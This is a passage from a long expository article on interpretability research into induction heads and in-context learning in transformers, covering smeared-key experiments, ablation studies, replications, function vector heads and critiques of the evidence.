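The six large models that Olsson and colleagues studied processed the same number of tokens per step for their first 2.1 billion tokens. On this account, they would have formed induction heads at about the same time whatever their size, so the shared timing is not a series of independent coincidences. Within each model, though, in-context learning still improved abruptly at the same time as induction heads formed.

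The equation probably does not transfer exactly to Anthropic's models. The small ones trained on texts of 8,192 tokens, with about a million tokens per step, and for these values the equation gives just under 0.4 billion tokens, well before 1–3 billion. But these texts were longer than any Aoyama and colleagues used, and the equation predicts when prefix matching begins to rise, not when the jump in in-context learning is complete.

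Induction heads also need data in which copying is useful. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text, varying how often an earlier token came back and how often it was followed by the same token as before. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however often earlier tokens came back. When 10% of the tokens were repeats, induction heads formed as long as the same token followed at least 30% of the time. In experiments with natural text, they did not form when the texts were 16 tokens or shorter, probably because such texts contain too few repeated pairs.

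### Smeared keys

To get closer to cause and effect, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. The keys in an ordinary one-layer model lack information about the preceding token, so the researchers mixed it in directly. In their smeared-key models, each head *h* has one extra trainable number, $\alpha^h$, and its key at position *j* becomes

$$\sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\right)k^h_{j-1}$$

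The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so training can set how much of each key comes from the current token and how much from the previous one.

Take the sequence D A B C A, and suppose that an A looking for another A adds 10 to the attention score when the key is entirely A's. If σ is 0.1, the scores at the final A are:

| Token | Where its key comes from | Score |
|---|---|---|
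| D | D only | 0 |
| A | 10% A, 90% D | 1 |
| B | 10% B, 90% A | 9 |
| C | 10% C, 90% B | 0 |
| A | 10% A, 90% C | 1 |

After softmax, B gets more than 99% of the attention. The values are not mixed, so the head copies B rather than the A before it, and one layer can now do what normally takes two.

If induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should show the jump too, and a deeper model with smeared keys might show it earlier. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. Olsson and colleagues found that the one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, while an ordinary one-layer model trained the same way did not. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than an ordinary two-layer model.

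This is better evidence than timing alone, because the researchers changed one thing and the jump moved with it. It suggests that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large improvement in in-context learning. However, smeared keys would help any head that benefits from knowing the previous token, so the change was not specific to induction heads. The smeared-key models also had only one or two layers. The researchers rated the evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where other mechanisms might contribute or take over later in training.

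#### Are two layers really necessary?

The experiment depends on the assumption that an ordinary one-layer transformer cannot form induction heads. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a version of this. For a one-layer model to do the task on every sequence of *n* tokens, the product of its number of heads, embedding dimension and bits of numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to *n*. A two-layer model needs only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and precision that grows with the logarithm of *n*.

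Their proof uses a sequence in which random bits, each a 0 or a 1, alternate with filler symbols. One filler is a question mark, the last token is another, and the model must output the bit that followed the first. In a single layer, a bit's contribution to each head's output cannot depend on the symbol before it. The heads would have to pass on enough information to recover every bit, since the first question mark could have come before any of them, and a small model cannot carry that much information.

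The proof does not establish how large a one-layer model must be for a text of a given length, because it does not specify the constant of proportionality. It also concerns models that get every case right, but an induction head can be useful even if it makes some mistakes. The one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained are therefore still needed to show what happens in practice.

#### A similar change in larger models

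In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) at Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, tested a related architecture on a much larger scale. They let each head mix in the previous token's value as well as its key. A single layer then learned the induction task perfectly and much faster than an ordinary two-layer model. An ordinary one-layer model struggled to learn it at all.

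They then trained full language models with and without the change. At 2.9 billion parameters, the change raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 36.5 to 38.6. At 19 billion, the average rose from 38.1 to 38.8, a difference small enough to be chance, since they trained only one model of each kind. At 1.5 billion, the change improved the training loss with all five random seeds.

These gains show that easy access to the previous token helps large models, but not that induction heads explain the gains. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the 2.9-billion-parameter model gained 4.0 points without worked examples and 3.6 points with five. If the change mainly improved learning from examples, one might expect a bigger gain with examples in the prompt. Only 17 of that model's 128 sets of keys and values ended up with the pattern that induction needs, in which the key comes mostly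 from the previous token and the value mostly from the current one. The change may have helped other heads in different ways.

### Removing heads from small models

Olsson and colleagues considered ablation by far their strongest evidence. They zeroed the output of one head at a time while reusing the attention weights from a normal run, as Elhage and colleagues had done. This removes what a head adds to the residual stream but keeps its influence on where later heads attend. A previous-token head may therefore seem unimportant, even though induction heads depend on it to find the right token. The method suits attention-only models because the heads' contributions to the logits essentially add up when the attention weights are fixed.

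In the small attention-only models, induction heads seemed to account for almost all of the token-loss difference from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing an induction head also changed the losses on individual tokens in roughly the opposite direction to the phase change, as if it partly undid what the model had learned then.

Oddly, removing most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues explained that a model can often predict the same token either from its general knowledge of language or by copying from earlier text. If removing heads weakens that general knowledge, copying can contribute more. The result also shows that the measure can rise when a model gets worse, if the decline is mainly at the start of the text.

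In small models with MLP layers, removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning, but their contribution is harder to measure. Zeroing a head may shift the inputs to later neurons and disrupt them, even if the head did nothing useful. Conversely, an MLP layer might use two heads but work nearly as well with only one, so removing either one alone would make it look unimportant. Olsson and colleagues therefore considered the evidence only suggestive for models with MLP layers, though they concluded that induction heads were the main mechanism of in-context learning in small attention-only models.

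Even the small models had exceptions. A six-layer attention-only model developed a head late in training that was not an induction head, but removing it had much the same effect as reversing the phase change. In a six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on in-context learning from removing the others. Olsson and colleagues did not know what either head did.

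The researchers ran no ablations on the six larger models because doing so would have taken too much compute. The number of heads grows roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters, and each ablation takes more compute in a larger model. Testing every head in the model with 13 billion parameters would take about 10,000 times as much compute as in the one with 13 million. The hypothesis therefore lacked ablation evidence for the larger models, where its claims were boldest, and other researchers later tried to fill that gap.

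### Heads that translate and match patterns

Instead, Olsson and colleagues looked in the largest model for induction heads that did more than copy. They presented three examples, all of which had positive scores on random text:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The literal copying head repeated names, phrases and whole sentences from *Harry Potter*. To test the translation head, the researchers gave the model a sentence about a temple, first in English, then in French and German. As the model read a translation, the head attended to the word in the earlier versions whose translation should come next. Its attention did not simply advance one token at a time, because the languages order their words differently and split them into different numbers of tokens.

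The translation head did not always raise the probability of the right word directly. Olsson and colleagues suspected that later layers had to process its output first, which would fit its low copying score. The example is evidence that the head finds the right word to translate, but it is weaker evidence of how the model produces the translation.

The pattern-matching example was closer to few-shot learning. The researchers wrote a list in which each line had two words and a number:

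- A month and an animal: 0
- A month and a fruit: 1
- A colour and an animal: 2
- A colour and a fruit: 3

A model could predict the number for "January bird" by looking for an earlier month and animal, such as "April fish". It should ignore "grey bird", which shares a word but belongs to a different category. On a range of similar problems, the head gave about 65% of its attention to the correct earlier positions just before the number. Because the researchers chose the categories at random, attention spread evenly over the earlier lines would put only about 25% on the correct ones.

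Olsson and colleagues suggested two possible explanations for why one head would both copy random tokens and match categories. The head might always match by similarity, and an exact copy is the closest possible match. Or it might copy literally when it works directly from the tokens, and match by meaning when earlier layers have already put similar words close together in the residual stream. Either explanation would make abstract matching a natural extension of the mechanism in small models.

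These examples make the hypothesis plausible for large models, but they are a handful of cases that the researchers chose for their interesting behaviour, so we can't use them to estimate how common such heads are. Nobody removed these heads from the model, so the examples also don't show how much its translations or pattern matching depended on them.

### From small models to large ones

One argument for this does not depend on these measurements. A mechanism that finds earlier examples and copies what followed them has more examples to choose from as a text gets longer, so it should make later tokens easier to predict. This argument also applies to large models, but it does not show what share of in-context learning comes from induction heads.

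Olsson and colleagues could make a stronger case for the two-layer attention-only model, because they saw no other good candidate to explain its in-context learning. Simple copying heads could contribute, but one-layer models also have them and never show the same sudden improvement. Larger models with MLP layers have many more possible mechanisms, so this process of elimination does not work for them.

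The argument that induction heads supply most in-context learning in large models relied heavily on continuity with small ones. Every model with more than one layer went through a phase change, formed induction heads and ended up with about the same token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues asked why, if the mechanism changes somewhere between small and large models, none of their measurements showed it.

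Induction heads formed in the last layer of the small attention-only models, but most of them formed in the first half of the models with 24 and 40 layers. Heads in the last layer can affect predictions only directly, while heads in the first half of a 40-layer model have at least 20 layers after them that can use or change their output. A head could therefore pass the same scoring tests in both kinds of model and have a different role in each, although the difference in position does not settle whether this happens.

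Larger models also have more heads, which makes the common-cause problem worse because they can form many combinations of heads that small models lack room for. If all these combinations form during the phase change, the ones other than induction heads could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do, at least above a certain model size. Olsson and colleagues thought this was the most compelling alternative to their hypothesis, and none of the measurements on the large models could rule it out.

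"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its evidence separately for the claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and the claim that they supply most of it. For small attention-only models, it rates the evidence for both claims as strong and causal. For small models with MLP layers, it rates the evidence as strong and causal for some contribution, but only medium for most. For large models, it rates the evidence for both claims as medium, with correlational and mechanistic evidence for some contribution but only correlational evidence for most.

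These ratings are reasonable, though "medium" seems generous for the largest models. Their snapshots were far apart, the researchers removed no heads from them, and the abstract examples covered few tasks. The data were consistent with induction heads providing either most of a large model's in-context learning or only a modest share of it.

Some results from other groups did not fit the hypothesis either. In 2021, O'Connor and Andreas found that scrambling the order of earlier words made them less useful for prediction, as one would expect if models copy sequences. But they also found that keeping only the nouns could slightly improve predictions. Olsson and colleagues replied that this happened only when O'Connor and Andreas retrained models on the altered text, and that the differences were small. Also in 2021, Xie and colleagues found that LSTMs, an older type of network without induction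 heads, learned better in context than transformers on a synthetic task. Olsson and colleagues suspected that the task lacked the structure in natural text that gives transformers their advantage.

### A measure that barely changes with size

The most puzzling result was that the token-loss difference depended so little on the model. After the phase change, it was about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. It also stayed about the same for the rest of training, even as the models improved in other ways.

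Olsson and colleagues checked whether this result depended on choosing the 50th and 500th tokens. For the large models, they compared the last token of a full 8,192-token text with tokens at many earlier positions. The differences still varied only slightly with model size, and for some positions the smaller models had a slight advantage.

The larger models were better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. After that, their loss fell by about the same amount as in smaller models. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

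| Model | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Difference | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1.8% to 2.7% |
| Large | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 8.2% to 12.2% |

Both models improve by a factor of 1.5, but they may be learning different things. The large model already predicts many easy tokens by the 50th position, so its later gains probably come from harder ones. Olsson and colleagues thought this made the result "strange" rather than "shocking", but they could not explain why large models' greater ability should so closely offset the greater difficulty of the remaining tokens.

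The same problem limits conclusions about a single model over time. Olsson and colleagues were more confident that induction heads supplied most in-context learning at the end of the phase change than at the end of training. More than 75% of the final token-loss difference appeared during the phase change, but the loss at the 50th token kept falling afterwards. To maintain a difference of 0.4 nats, the model had to keep finding new ways to improve its predictions at the 500th token as well, and these might not involve induction heads.

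"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, had found that few-shot accuracy on some tasks, such as arithmetic, can change abruptly as models get larger. A measure that gives nearly the same result for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters cannot capture that change. Even if induction heads explained all 0.4 nats, researchers would still need to find out why large models learn so much more from the examples in a prompt.

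## What convinced early readers, and what they doubted

AI safety researchers were among the first to discuss *Zoom In* publicly, in March 2020. One of them welcomed its three claims mainly because others could build on them. If networks contain meaningful circuits, finding another one is a scientific result, and if circuits recur across models, that result may remain useful after the model is obsolete. The newsletter Dynamically Typed found the evidence for features and circuits substantive and praised the illustrations and the comparison with the microscope.

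### Objections from 2020

One reader, who had not yet finished the article, doubted that networks work in steps a person could follow. Very deep residual networks work well, and each of their layers adds a correction to the output of earlier layers. That looks more like gradual adjustment than a series of decisions.

Transformers were later a good test of this objection, because all their layers add to one residual stream. Nanda, who had worked on the 2022 paper and since left Anthropic, said in a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that researchers can delete the last several layers of a language model and often still get decent predictions. This supports the idea of gradual adjustment. But an induction head works in two definite steps within the same kind of stream. A network can evidently do both, though researchers had traced those steps exactly only in very small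 models.

A more general doubt was that some computations may have no readable structure. The example was Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to simple rules. Predicting one cell one step ahead is easy, but predicting it a million steps ahead seems to require running the entire grid. Defenders of circuits replied that trained networks learn from a world full of recurring structure, such as trees and cars, and may come to reflect it. That is a reason to expect some readable circuits in an image classifier, but it doesn't establish how much of the network they cover.

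The most practical objection was that researchers might learn to explain 95% of a network's weights and still miss something important, such as deception, in the other 5%. One suggestion was to rebuild only the understood part and measure how much performance it loses. Readers disagreed about whether anything so important could end up in the unexplained part by accident, and nobody had data to settle it. The handmade curve detectors in *Curve Circuits* were a very small version of the proposed test, and they handled colour and texture worse than the originals.

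### Two replications

Olsson and colleagues invited outside researchers who were already studying induction heads to comment on their paper, and published two replications with it. In the first, Adam Scherlis reported that his group at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reliably found induction heads in two-layer attention-only transformers, often with one previous-token head in the first layer and one induction head in the second.

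To check how well the standard description fits these heads, the group replaced a head's attention scores with idealized ones and compared the damage with that from removing the head:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{idealized}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss. The last column of the table uses invented losses, in which removing either head raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.10.

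| Head | Idealized attention | Share recovered | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Exactly the previous token | 99% | 3.001 |
| Induction head | The first token in the text, and any token that followed an earlier copy of the current one | About 65% | 3.035 |
| Induction head | The same, plus matches two tokens long | About 75% | 3.025 |

The 99% means that "attends to the previous token" almost completely describes where the first head needs to attend. The 65% means that about a third of the induction head's benefit depends on attention that the A B … A rule leaves out. Matching A B C … A B recovers a further 10 percentage points. Nanda gave an example on AXRP of why a longer match helps. If the headline "Red cat found in Berkeley" appears twice, an earlier "Red cat found in" is a much better guide to the next word than an earlier "in" alone, because "in" is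 so common.

About a quarter of the benefit remained unexplained. Chan and colleagues later found that the simplest account explained only 35%, but their test was stricter. They restricted the information that entered the heads' queries, keys and values, while Scherlis's group changed only where a head attended, not what it copied.

Tom Lieberum, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, looked for induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two families of publicly available language models. He used the behavioural definition from the 2022 paper and found candidates mostly from the middle layers onward. He gave the models a passage from *Harry Potter* with its first paragraph repeated. In the clearest cases, such as one head in the largest GPT-2, almost every token in the repeat attended to the token that had followed it the first time. The behaviour therefore also occurs outside Anthropic's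 models, but this test doesn't establish how the heads find their targets, which in GPT-2 may involve copying positions.

Lieberum also questioned the search for a minimum text length at which induction heads form. He had seen models learn induction from artificial sequences of only four tokens, and suspected that this length depends on how useful copying is in the data. Experiments by Aoyama and colleagues later supported this view.

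Both replications came from people who already found the work promising, but "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" included Scherlis's figures even though they did not fit the simple account well. Nanda later mapped induction heads in 40 open models, which soon made it hard to dispute that the heads exist. Neither replication tested the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Scherlis's group measured the overall loss, and Lieberum reported no ablations.

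### Evidence and presentation

The weights of InceptionV1 were real evidence, because they could have contradicted the labels that Olah and colleagues gave its neurons. The researchers had expected the weights to be a mess. But they also used those labels to interpret the weights, so a plausible pattern can support a label that is only partly right.

Rebuilding a mechanism by hand is better evidence, because the description has to produce something that works. A safety researcher who reviewed the thread in 2021 thought the handmade curve detectors were a good validation of the method. The reviewer had usually been convinced after three kinds of evidence, and was impressed that the articles then added more. The reviewer also pointed out that 50,000 weights is very far from the billions in a large language model.

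The bump in the loss curve is a different kind of evidence because people can see it without interpreting a neuron or a head. It shows that a large change happens early in training, but only the other experiments connect that change to induction heads. Olsson and colleagues also trained some small models on books alone and saw the same phase change. This was a useful check because all the models trained on a given dataset had read the same texts in the same order.

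The plot of training paths in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads", which turn sharply during the phase change, is harder to assess. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Nanda what its two axes represented, and neither knew. The turn confirms that the models' predictions began to change in a new way, but much of the plot's appeal is visual.

Olsson and colleagues graded each claim by the strength of its evidence. This added no evidence, but it let readers accept their account of small models without accepting their account of large ones. Olsson and colleagues hoped to make it normal to publish indirect evidence even when it was inconclusive.

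Filan was more suspicious of the number of arguments, saying he rarely saw a paper in which three lines of evidence supported a claim and the fourth ruled it out. Nanda answered that researchers usually discard bad ideas while exploring, and run the polished experiments once they are fairly confident. Even then, major bugs invalidated results for the 2022 paper several times, and the team had to rerun experiments. He advised readers to ask how many assumptions the arguments share. Several of the paper's arguments assume that certain heads were correctly labelled as induction heads. Because the smeared-key experiment doesn't rely on those labels, it adds more evidence than another measurement of the same heads would.

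Nanda called the sixth argument, which extends the conclusion from small models to large ones, "kind of cheating". He agreed with its conclusion but thought the argument mostly restated the other five and shouldn't have been listed separately. The concession is significant because the claim about large models relied heavily on this argument.

If researchers run their polished experiments only after they are convinced of an idea, readers cannot tell how many other ideas the researchers tried. Psychology had a similar problem and adopted pre-registration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points to such reforms as a model for interpretability.

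Induction heads are also easy to explain, which helps the idea spread but doesn't make it true. Nanda said that in several projects he had mentored, an elegant hypothesis had turned out to be wrong or to miss a simpler, less attractive explanation. But simplicity does make a hypothesis easier to test. Scherlis's group could write down the ideal attention pattern only because the rule was so exact, and they used that pattern to find out how much the rule missed. By 2023, Nanda thought the strict rule was correct and important but did not cover everything induction heads do.

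The interactive figures in the 2022 paper also served partly as evidence, since readers could point at a word, see where a head attended and look for mistakes. But the authors had chosen both the heads and the texts. Lieberum's interactive version covered every head in his models, though on only one passage.

### Selected examples and weak hypotheses

In October 2020, Leavitt and Morcos warned in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that a striking picture can make people feel they understand a network whether or not the picture is accurate. They gave the example of a neuron that responds to random noise. An optimizer looking for its ideal input may settle on a plain grey square, the average of all noise images, although actual noise looks like static. In an image with 150,528 independent pixel values, the number that InceptionV1 takes in, noise with a standard deviation of 1 typically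 lies about

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$$

units from that average, and almost never close to it.

They also thought that pictures of single neurons encourage three assumptions:

- The picture represents how the neuron usually behaves.
- The neuron is responsible for a definite part of what the network does.
- The neuron is typical of the network.

Leavitt and Morcos listed *Zoom In* among works that based their claims only on visualization or qualitative properties. That was too harsh, since the paper also reported tests with drawn curves and read circuits from weights. For curve detectors, the thread later tested the first assumption thoroughly. It did much less to test the second, because showing that later neurons use the curve detectors does not show how much the network's answers depend on them. The third is doubtful for these neurons, which researchers chose partly because curves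 are easy to study.

The choice of induction heads raises a similar problem. Nanda, who joined Anthropic after their discovery, guessed that researchers had noticed them early because they are very useful to a model and easy to see. When a text repeats, a plot of an induction head's attention shows a clear diagonal stripe. Mechanisms without such a visible pattern could be just as common but much harder to find.

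Olah and colleagues had answered some of this in advance by arguing that editing a circuit's weights could falsify an explanation of it. They also thought their seven arguments for curve detectors met the standards of neuroscience as they understood them. Neuroscientists had directly influenced those arguments. In 2019, Brian Wandell criticized the group for not using tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response as a stimulus gradually changes, and stressed the importance of studying families of neurons. The group used the rotated photographs to plot tuning curves and study a family of neurons.

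The answer was convincing for curve detectors, but much less so for the dog-head circuit, whose weights the group had planned to edit. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that the field's causal and mechanistic work meets Leavitt and Morcos's standard better than the research they criticized, but describes that work's hypotheses as only weakly to moderately falsifiable.

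#### A neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) illustrated the doubt about selected examples with a concrete case in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran sentences through BERT, a Google language model, and read the ones that most activated a given neuron. On a set of questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, it seemed to respond to historical events or sentences that begin with a date. On novels, the sentences that activated it most described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

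Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences had strongly activated anything or had been drawn at random:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Top sentences for a random mixture of neurons | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) |

Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues explained this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences that rank highest along almost any direction are likely to share a theme. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the theme changes with the dataset.

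"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" used "neurons" to mean the 768 numbers in BERT's final output, not the neurons inside its MLP layers. Individual numbers in a residual stream need not mean anything, which would explain why random mixtures of them did just as well. The result is therefore weak evidence that neurons lack meaning, though it gives strong reason not to trust the examples that activate a neuron most when they come from a single dataset. Nanda cited it on AXRP as a reason for caution, though he thought such examples still reveal something real about a neuron.

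This illusion was less likely for the curve detectors, because researchers had tested them on drawings that look nothing like ImageNet photographs. It was also less likely for induction heads under their basic definition, which was tested on random tokens. The risk was greater for the heads that translated and matched patterns, since Olsson and colleagues showed their more abstract behaviour on only a few kinds of text.

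## 2023 to 2026: the induction-head claim retested

Olsson and colleagues had not established what a large model loses without its induction heads, or whether it loses the ability to learn a task from examples. From 2024, several groups tested both questions on openly available models. The first results supported their 2022 claim.

### Why induction heads form suddenly

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on a miniature few-shot task. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the characters, whose label the model had to give. Labels changed at random between sequences, so memorizing them didn't help. For a long time the model picked one of the two labels in the sequence and was right half the time. Then induction heads formed and accuracy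 jumped to 99.99%.

To explain the jump, Singh and colleagues identified three parts of the mechanism: a previous-token head, the matching of the current character to an earlier one, and the copying of the label to the output. They fixed some parts in their finished state from the start of training and watched the rest develop. Matching and copying each improved fairly smoothly when the other two parts were fixed, and the jump came from learning all three together.

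A simplified version of their toy model shows why. Suppose the three parts have strengths *a*, *b* and *c*, and the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

Training then raises *a* at a rate of $(1-abc)\,bc$. If all three strengths are 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. If *a* is still 0.1 but *b* and *c* are already 1, the rate is 0.9, about 90 times as fast. Each part is almost useless until the others work, so the loss hardly moves for a while and then falls quickly.

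The experiment also found redundancy, which the 2022 ablations could have missed because they removed one head at a time. All eight heads in the second layer behaved somewhat like induction heads. The strongest could reach about 98% accuracy alone, but the other seven could do equally well without it.

### Removing heads from larger models

*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) looked for induction heads in a model with 66 billion parameters. According to Crosbie and Shutova's *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), the 2022 paper found some overlap between the heads that mattered for few-shot tasks and those with high prefix-matching scores, but did not measure what induction heads contributed. Crosbie and Shutova measured this in Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They took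 the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced their outputs with average values. For comparison, they did the same to random heads in the same layers.

Their main tasks used patterns that a model was unlikely to know from training. In one, the label was "Foo" if four letters repeated a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if the letters were random. In another, the label was "Foo" for a fruit and an animal, and "Bar" for a piece of furniture and a profession. If the question was "mango shark", the examples could not include "mango monkey", so the model had to match categories rather than words. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B in per cent.

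| Task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters, 10 examples | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Word pairs, two labels, 10 examples | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, four labels, 20 examples | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |

The largest loss from removing 1% of heads was 31.6 percentage points, in the first row. In InternLM2-20B, the loss on the same task was 14.7 points. Crosbie and Shutova also measured how much ten examples improved accuracy on ordinary language tasks, compared with none. When Llama-3-8B judged whether a sentence was subjective, removing 1% of heads as induction heads cut this improvement by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. Hate speech detection was an exception, where removing induction heads did not have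 a clearly larger effect than removing random ones.

In a further test, researchers left the heads in place but stopped them attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Accuracy on the repeated letters fell to 65.3%, almost as far as when they removed the heads. This suggests that the heads improve accuracy through the attention pattern expected of induction. However, the blocked positions included the examples' labels, so the block would have impaired any head that gathers information from labels, whatever it does with that information.

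Large models use induction heads for copying. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) tested how well Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recalls a list in order. After recalling one item, the intact model recalled the next with a probability of 0.98. Removing 50 induction heads lowered this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. It was less clear that few-shot learning also works by copying.

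### Function vector heads

The prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:" does not contain its answer, Lima. The model has to infer that the task is to name capitals and then apply it to Peru. In 2023, Todd et al. and Hendel et al. independently found vectors inside language models that represent such tasks. Todd et al. called them function vectors.

To make a function vector, researchers run a model on many prompts that demonstrate the same task, average the outputs of certain attention heads, and add these averages together. They can then add the result to the residual stream while the model reads a prompt without examples. With a function vector for antonyms, the model tends to answer with the opposite of the word it is given. The heads whose outputs carry this information about the task are called function vector heads, and they differ from induction heads, which pass on a token from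 the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 with 7 billion. They gave every head two scores. The induction score is a version of the 2022 prefix-matching score, for 50 random tokens that appear twice:

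$$S_I = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

Here $a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$ is the attention from a token's second appearance to the token that followed its first appearance. They averaged this attention over 1,000 sequences and divided by the total attention, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

They calculated the function vector score in three steps:

1. They ran the model on prompts with ten correct examples of a task and averaged the head's output.
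2. They shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task.
3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompt, replaced the head's output with the average from step 1, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

For example, if the probability of the right answer rises from 5% on the shuffled prompt to 9% after the replacement, the head scores 0.04 on that prompt.

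The induction score measures only where a head attends, whereas the function vector score already measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, so heads chosen by the function vector score should matter for few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by scoring the heads on 26 tasks and testing them on 19 others. Some of the test tasks were variations on the scoring tasks, but a head could not do well merely by helping with the exact tasks used to select it.

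They counted the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads, and the top 2% by function vector score as function vector heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head belonged to both groups, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores were related, since in most models the heads in one group ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score.

#### Ablation with exclusion

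Yin and Steinhardt first ranked heads by induction score and by function vector score, then removed the top 1% to 20% of each list. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, in line with Crosbie and Shutova's results, and removing function vector heads reduced it even more. As they removed more heads, the two effects became more similar. The two lists also overlapped more, so some of the accuracy loss attributed to induction heads might have come from function vector heads.

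To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt used a method they called ablation with exclusion. When removing induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function vector score, and they did the reverse when removing function vector heads. For example, to remove 50 induction heads from a model with 1,024 heads, they would set aside the top 2% of function vector heads (about 20) and remove the 50 remaining heads with the highest induction scores.

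In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still hurt it badly, and the gap widened with model size. The two kinds of head had similar effects only in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. Its function vector scores were very low, possibly because it is too small to form strong function vector heads.

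The token-loss difference, by contrast, depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although this gap narrowed with size. In models below 160 million parameters, neither group mattered much more than random heads. This is odd, since induction heads had accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference in the small attention-only models tested in 2022. Part of the reason may be that the models Yin and Steinhardt tested have MLP layers.

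Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function vector heads from their ablations, so some of the performance loss they measured may have come from removing heads that act as both induction heads and function vector heads. Their tasks may also have favoured copying, because the right answer was always one of a few labels already used in the examples.

### Why the two measures disagree

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations with exclusion on three models of about 3 billion parameters and found the same opposite patterns. They also measured how much each ablation raised the loss at each position in a text. After the first few tokens, removing function vector heads raised the loss by a roughly constant amount, while the increase from removing induction heads kept growing through the text.

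This goes a long way towards explaining the conflict. The token-loss difference compares two positions in the same text, so equal damage at both positions cancels out. The table shows this with invented losses:

| Model | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.50 | 2.10 | 0.40 |
| Without function vector heads | 2.80 | 2.40 | 0.40 |
| Without induction heads | 2.55 | 2.30 | 0.25 |

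Removing the function vector heads does more harm at both positions, yet the measure does not register it.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested more directly what the token-loss difference measures. They trained a billion-parameter model but ignored its errors on tokens that an induction head could have predicted. For example, if the pair of tokens A B appeared twice in a text, the second B did not count toward the training loss. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss, which shows how often copying helps predict ordinary text.

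The token-loss difference improved suddenly in a model trained normally, but worsened over time in the model trained without tokens that copying could predict. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated it using only tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden improvement disappeared from the normal model, and the two models no longer differed significantly. The sudden improvement that Olsson and colleagues found therefore seems to have been mostly an improvement in copying. This fits their own analysis of *Harry Potter*, in which most of the changed predictions involved repeated tokens.

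### What the results refute

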